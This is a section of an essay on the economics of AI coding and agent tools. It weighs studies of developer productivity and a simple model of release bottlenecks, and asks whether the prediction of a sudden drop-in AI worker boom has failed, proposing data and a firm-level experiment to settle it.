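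### More code, but not much more software

Studies of what people produce with AI give a better idea of its value than sales do, and the early ones were discouraging. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

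The follow-up, which METR began in August 2025 and reported the next February, suggested a speedup rather than the slowdown METR had measured earlier. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR did not trust these estimates. It had trouble finding developers who would work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the real saving was probably larger.

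*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Each developer's number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not obviously bad. But developers told to double their output can split their work into smaller pull requests, and a firm reverses only the changes in which somebody notices a fault.

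According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not keep pace.

A simple model shows how so much extra activity can produce so little extra software. Suppose that writing code takes a share *s* of the time needed for a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Then:

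releases per month, compared with before = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ 2.8)

If coding takes 36% of the time, a 180% increase in code output would raise releases by about 30%, which matches the actual rise. The other 64% goes to work such as deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%. The model is crude, since 180% is the top of the range and developers may have put the extra code into larger releases, but it does explain why a better coding tool soon stops helping.

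Science shows a similar pattern. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. The growing backlog is more convincing, because scientists have little reason to invent such a problem.

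These results fit Aschenbrenner's view of intermediate tools. A tool that speeds up one stage leaves the firm to reorganise all the others, while a drop-in worker that could also test, review and release the software would remove more of the delay. But some of the remaining time goes on deciding what is worth making, and agents did worst at that kind of judgement in Epoch AI's trials on its own work.

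### Has the prediction failed?

On one reading, the prediction has already failed, because firms and individuals did not wait for a finished worker. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and revenue grew quickly on sales of chatbots, coding tools and partly independent agents. Each release also did a little more of the job. If this continues, there will be no long quiet period followed by a boom, and the drop-in worker will arrive as the latest in a series of products that firms already use.

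On the other reading, nobody has tested the prediction, because no drop-in worker exists. Epoch AI's staff would have sent back everything the best agents produced for them, and every product in the table above needs supervision or a long installation. Aschenbrenner predicted what would happen once such a worker became available, so his prediction cannot have failed yet.

The second reading is correct about the jump itself. But if "drop-in" means easy to adopt, this reading also makes the prediction impossible to disprove, because any agent that firms found hard to adopt would not qualify. The test therefore has to define the worker by what it can do. One fair standard would be that a firm accepts the agent's work with no more checking than it gives a recent hire's.

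Even so, intermediate tools have already weakened one part of the argument by earning far more than a long period of schlep would suggest, even if much of the extra output has not yet reached customers. The evidence on whether better agents are easier to install is mixed, because dots are easy to start but Presence is not.

The boom also needs the worker to become good enough for most firms at about the same time, which looks unlikely. Agents are much better at programming than at drawing floor plans or editing video, so they will probably reach the standard in one kind of work after another. A software company might see a sudden jump while an architect's office sees no change. An uneven jump like this may have happened this year. Reports in the spring put OpenAI's annualised revenue at a little over $25 billion and Anthropic's at nearly $20 billion, so if those figures and Todd's are comparable,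 the total more than doubled within months. But these figures don't show how much of the growth came from agents that replaced work rather than tools that people used themselves.

Limited computing power could also slow a surge in adoption. OpenAI first limited Dots to subscribers paying at least $100 a month because running them took so much computing power. It opened them to cheaper plans two months later, after making its models more efficient. It reports that GPT-6.2 Sol does the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs. If millions of firms wanted an AI worker in the same year, sellers would probably raise prices or ration access until they had enough chips to run them all.

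### Data that would settle the question

Four kinds of data would help to separate a boom from steady growth.

- Set-up time. Firms could record the staff hours between buying an agent and first relying on its work without checking every item. Steady growth implies that these hours fall a little with each generation, whereas a boom needs them to collapse.
- Latecomers. If a drop-in worker lets firms skip the tools, a firm that ignored chatbots in 2025 should be able to catch up within months. If reorganising work matters more, the early adopters will stay ahead. Records of what the same firms spend on AI each month would show which happens.
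- The growth rate of revenue. At a doubling every six months, $100 billion in July 2026 becomes $200 billion in January 2027 and $400 billion the following July. On an ordinary chart this looks like an explosion, but the rate of growth has not changed. A boom would have to run well above that line.
- Finished output. Software releases, closed accounts or completed client projects per employee would show whether the extra activity reaches anyone. The count of staff hours should include the time people spend on review.

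The most useful comparison would cover the jobs the prediction is about. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection.

A large firm could run the experiment itself. If it had 40 similar sales teams, it could give 20 of them, chosen at random, an agent with a role, its own account and responsibility for the monthly report, and let the other 20 keep their chatbots. After six months it could compare the finished reports, the mistakes that customers or accountants found, and total staff hours. Because every team would have some form of AI, the firm would avoid the problem METR had with people refusing to work without it. The agent would be close to Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker if its teams gained within weeks without the firm rearranging their work, but it would still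 be a tool if they gained little until the firm had rearranged the work around it.
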